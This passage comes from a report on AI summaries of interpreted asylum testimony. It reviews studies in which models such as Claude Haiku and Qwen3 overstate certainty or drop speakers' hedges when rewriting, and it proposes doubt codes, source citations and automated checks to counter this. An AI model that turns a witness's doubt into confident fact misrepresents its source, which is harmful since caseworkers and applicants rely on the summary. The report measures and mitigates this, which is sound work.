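| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% |
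| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 presented it as the explanation. On radiology sentences, however, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Testimony can pass through several such steps if one model corrects the transcript, another summarises it and a third shortens the summary for a decision letter.

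Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, fewer than Haiku, but its rate on radiology paraphrases, 27.4%, was almost the same as Haiku's. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The rates were much lower for whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. Those figures cover only statements that the researchers could match to one in the output, so they exclude any doubtful statement that the model left out. The researchers also had not validated their document-level method against human judgments.

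Summaries may be especially likely to lose spoken hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. Witnesses mostly use conversational hedges, such as "I think" and "sort of".

None of these experiments used interpreted testimony, and they tested ordinary hedges, not symbols such as "(?)" or [U/I]. A model might preserve a symbol more reliably than a hedge because it stands out, or it might delete the symbol as clutter. Developers would have to test this with their own transcripts.

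### Carrying the marks through

Asking the model to be careful helps only partly. Belem and colleagues instructed models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty, which together lowered distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level. In Jung and Choi's Korean experiment, a general warning about transcription errors did not reliably help.

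A more promising approach is to mark the specific words in doubt before the model sees the transcript. The transcript might contain "fifty days (D7: fifteen or fifty, recording unclear, 14:32)", and the model would be instructed to copy the code D7 into any sentence that uses the number. A program can then search the summary for D7, which is much easier than judging whether a sentence sounds cautious enough.

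The codes that mark uncertain wording should come from the transcriber, the recogniser or a second interpreter, not from the summarising model's own confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research finding that models' hedges do not reliably reflect their internal confidence. If a model writes "probably" without a code to support it, the reader cannot tell where the doubt came from.

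The developer can also require a source reference for every statement. The Home Office left these references out of its asylum summaries. Every line of a US federal transcript is already numbered, so a model could cite the page and line. References to a recording need timestamps, and each should start the audio a few seconds early so that the listener also hears the question.

References also make automatic checking more accurate. The checking model that Sung and colleagues used missed most unsupported statements when it had to search a whole conversation, but caught 63.6% of them when given the relevant passage. A stricter setting raised that to 77.1%, but the checker then also rejected a fifth of the supported statements. People chose the passages in that test, so the results would be worse if a summarising model cited the wrong lines.

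The check after generation could work like this:

1. Split the summary into single facts and find the passage that each one cites.
2. Test whether the passage supports the fact.
3. If the passage contains a doubt code for a detail in the summary, confirm that the summary includes the same code.
4. Send any sentence that fails back for rewriting, or to a person.
5. List the doubt codes for details that the summary left out.

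Step 5 catches summaries that leave out a difficult detail. If a summary omits how long the woman was detained, the reader should still learn that the transcript contains an unresolved answer. Belem and colleagues likewise suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change how certain the wording is, but they did not test this.

### Whether readers use the marks

Marking likely errors does not necessarily help people find them. After testing confidence scores, Kuhn and colleagues ran a user study with 36 people. Error marks based on the scores did not make correcting a transcript more efficient, and the participants did not find the marks helpful.

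One likely reason is that roughly half of the words flagged in those tests were correct. A caseworker who replayed the first few and found no errors might reasonably ignore the rest. A summary should therefore mark only details that could affect the decision, such as dates, names, numbers, negatives and the order of events.

Readers may also misunderstand the symbols, even with a key beside them. Some forensic transcribers have found that lay readers ignore brackets and choose whichever alternative suits their view of the case. Similarly, the cautious introduction "some people think they hear" did not stop the students from accepting a false phrase.

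Hedged wording seems to influence readers. Belem and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their beliefs more after reading confident AI output, and relied on it too much. But people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 people compared pairs of texts for the same study, their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two caseworkers could therefore read "possibly fifty days" quite differently, while "fifteen or fifty days, recording unclear" leaves less room for interpretation.

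These experiments used scientific texts, transcripts and a crisis call. They do not show whether a caseworker would replay a marked passage, or would trust the applicant less because of the mark.

### Should a summary question the official record?

One view is that a summary should follow the official record without questioning the interpretation. A hearing needs a single text that everyone can cite. The parties can question a trained interpreter, whereas a program that substitutes its own translation may make errors that nobody can explain. Casting doubt on accurate interpreting could also harm the speaker.

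Official guidance partly supports this position. EUAA's *Practical Guide on Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* (2024), which is not legally binding, describes interpreters as "a mirror" between the people involved. In Wisconsin, a court interpreter working at a hearing may not act as an expert witness on the quality of an existing translation, so a party who wants to challenge the translation must bring its own expert. By the same reasoning, an AI summary is the wrong place to question a translation's quality.

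The opposing view is that a summary should show known doubts and point to the audio. Courts already treat a recording as more authoritative than its transcript. Under the Wisconsin guidance, the recording is primary and the transcript is "merely an aid", and French and Fraser note that judges must tell jurors that the recording is the evidence. In EU asylum cases, the audio prevails over the written text if doubts remain.

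Richardson, Haworth and Deamer, in *For the Record: Questioning Transcription Processes in Legal Contexts*, write that institutions typically assume their written records are adequate and often examine them very little. A related article, *For the Record: applying linguistics to improve evidential consistency*, reports that studies of official transcripts, including those of interpreted interviews, have all found serious problems. Researchers may have chosen transcripts they already suspected, so these findings don't give an error rate, but they are a good reason to allow that the record may be wrong.

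Audio cannot always settle doubts about wording, as defenders of the record can point out. It may contain only the interpreter's voice, and Fraser's experiments show that listeners can confidently hear words that are not there. These limits are a reason to have a qualified listener check the audio carefully, but they do not justify hiding the doubt. NAJIT's *Onsite Simultaneous Interpretation of a Sound File is Not Recommended* (2016) describes the alternative, in which an interpreter renders a recording aloud in court without a prepared transcript and translation. The official record is then the only thing to consult when someone challenges a passage.

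Even a summary that follows the record is not fully neutral, because summarizing requires choosing what to include. NAJIT warns that transcribers who write summaries must judge what is important, which is outside their expertise. A model makes the same choice when it summarizes a transcript, and if it leaves out a known doubt about the wording, it is choosing one reading over another.

The case for showing doubts is stronger, as long as the summary never replaces the interpreter's words without marking the change. The main text can follow the record while a note beside it describes the conflict and gives its source. If only software has found a mismatch, a second qualified interpreter should confirm it before the caseworker sees it.

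### An illustration

In this invented case, a woman gives an asylum interview in Spanish, and the recording contains both her voice and the interpreter's. A second interpreter has listened to one disputed passage.

**Unmarked summary:** The claimant spent fifty days in detention in Santoril. Her brother paid for her release. She left home after the police returned.

**Marked summary:** The claimant spoke Spanish, and this summary follows the interpreter's English. She said she was detained for fifteen or fifty days (recording of the interpreter unclear, 14:32) in a town the transcriber spelled by sound as "Santoril" (15:06). She said she thought her brother had paid for her release (16:10). According to the interpreter, she left home after the police returned, but a second interpreter heard her say "before" (17:45).

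The marked version is several times as long, so a real summary could not treat every sentence this way. But it shows the caseworker how to handle each uncertainty. A Spanish speaker could probably settle the number by replaying the woman's own answer, because "quince" (fifteen) and "cincuenta" (fifty) sound quite different. There is no need to replay what she said about her brother's payment, because she was unsure of it herself, and her account should include that doubt.

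The evidence for these design choices varies:

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Checking the output as well as instructing the model | Evidence from scientific sentences, where instructions alone left many changes |
| Citing the passage behind each statement | Evidence from telephone conversations that it helps an automatic checker |
| Writing down what one hears before seeing the candidates | Evidence that suggestions sway listeners; judgment that a written answer helps |
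| Marking only details that could affect the decision | Evidence of many false alarms; judgment about which details matter |
| Using codes for doubtful words | Judgment |
| Naming the cause of each doubt | Judgment |
| Keeping the interpreter's version in the main text | Judgment about fair procedure |

An experiment with caseworkers could test several of the judgments at once. Researchers could give three groups the same interview and a summary with planted errors. The summary would be unmarked for one group, carry a general "uncertain" label for another, and name the cause of each doubt for the third. The researchers could then record who replays the audio, who finds the errors and how credible each group thinks the applicant is. If the marks helped caseworkers find errors but made the applicant seem less credible, the wording would need to change before anyone used the marks on real claims.
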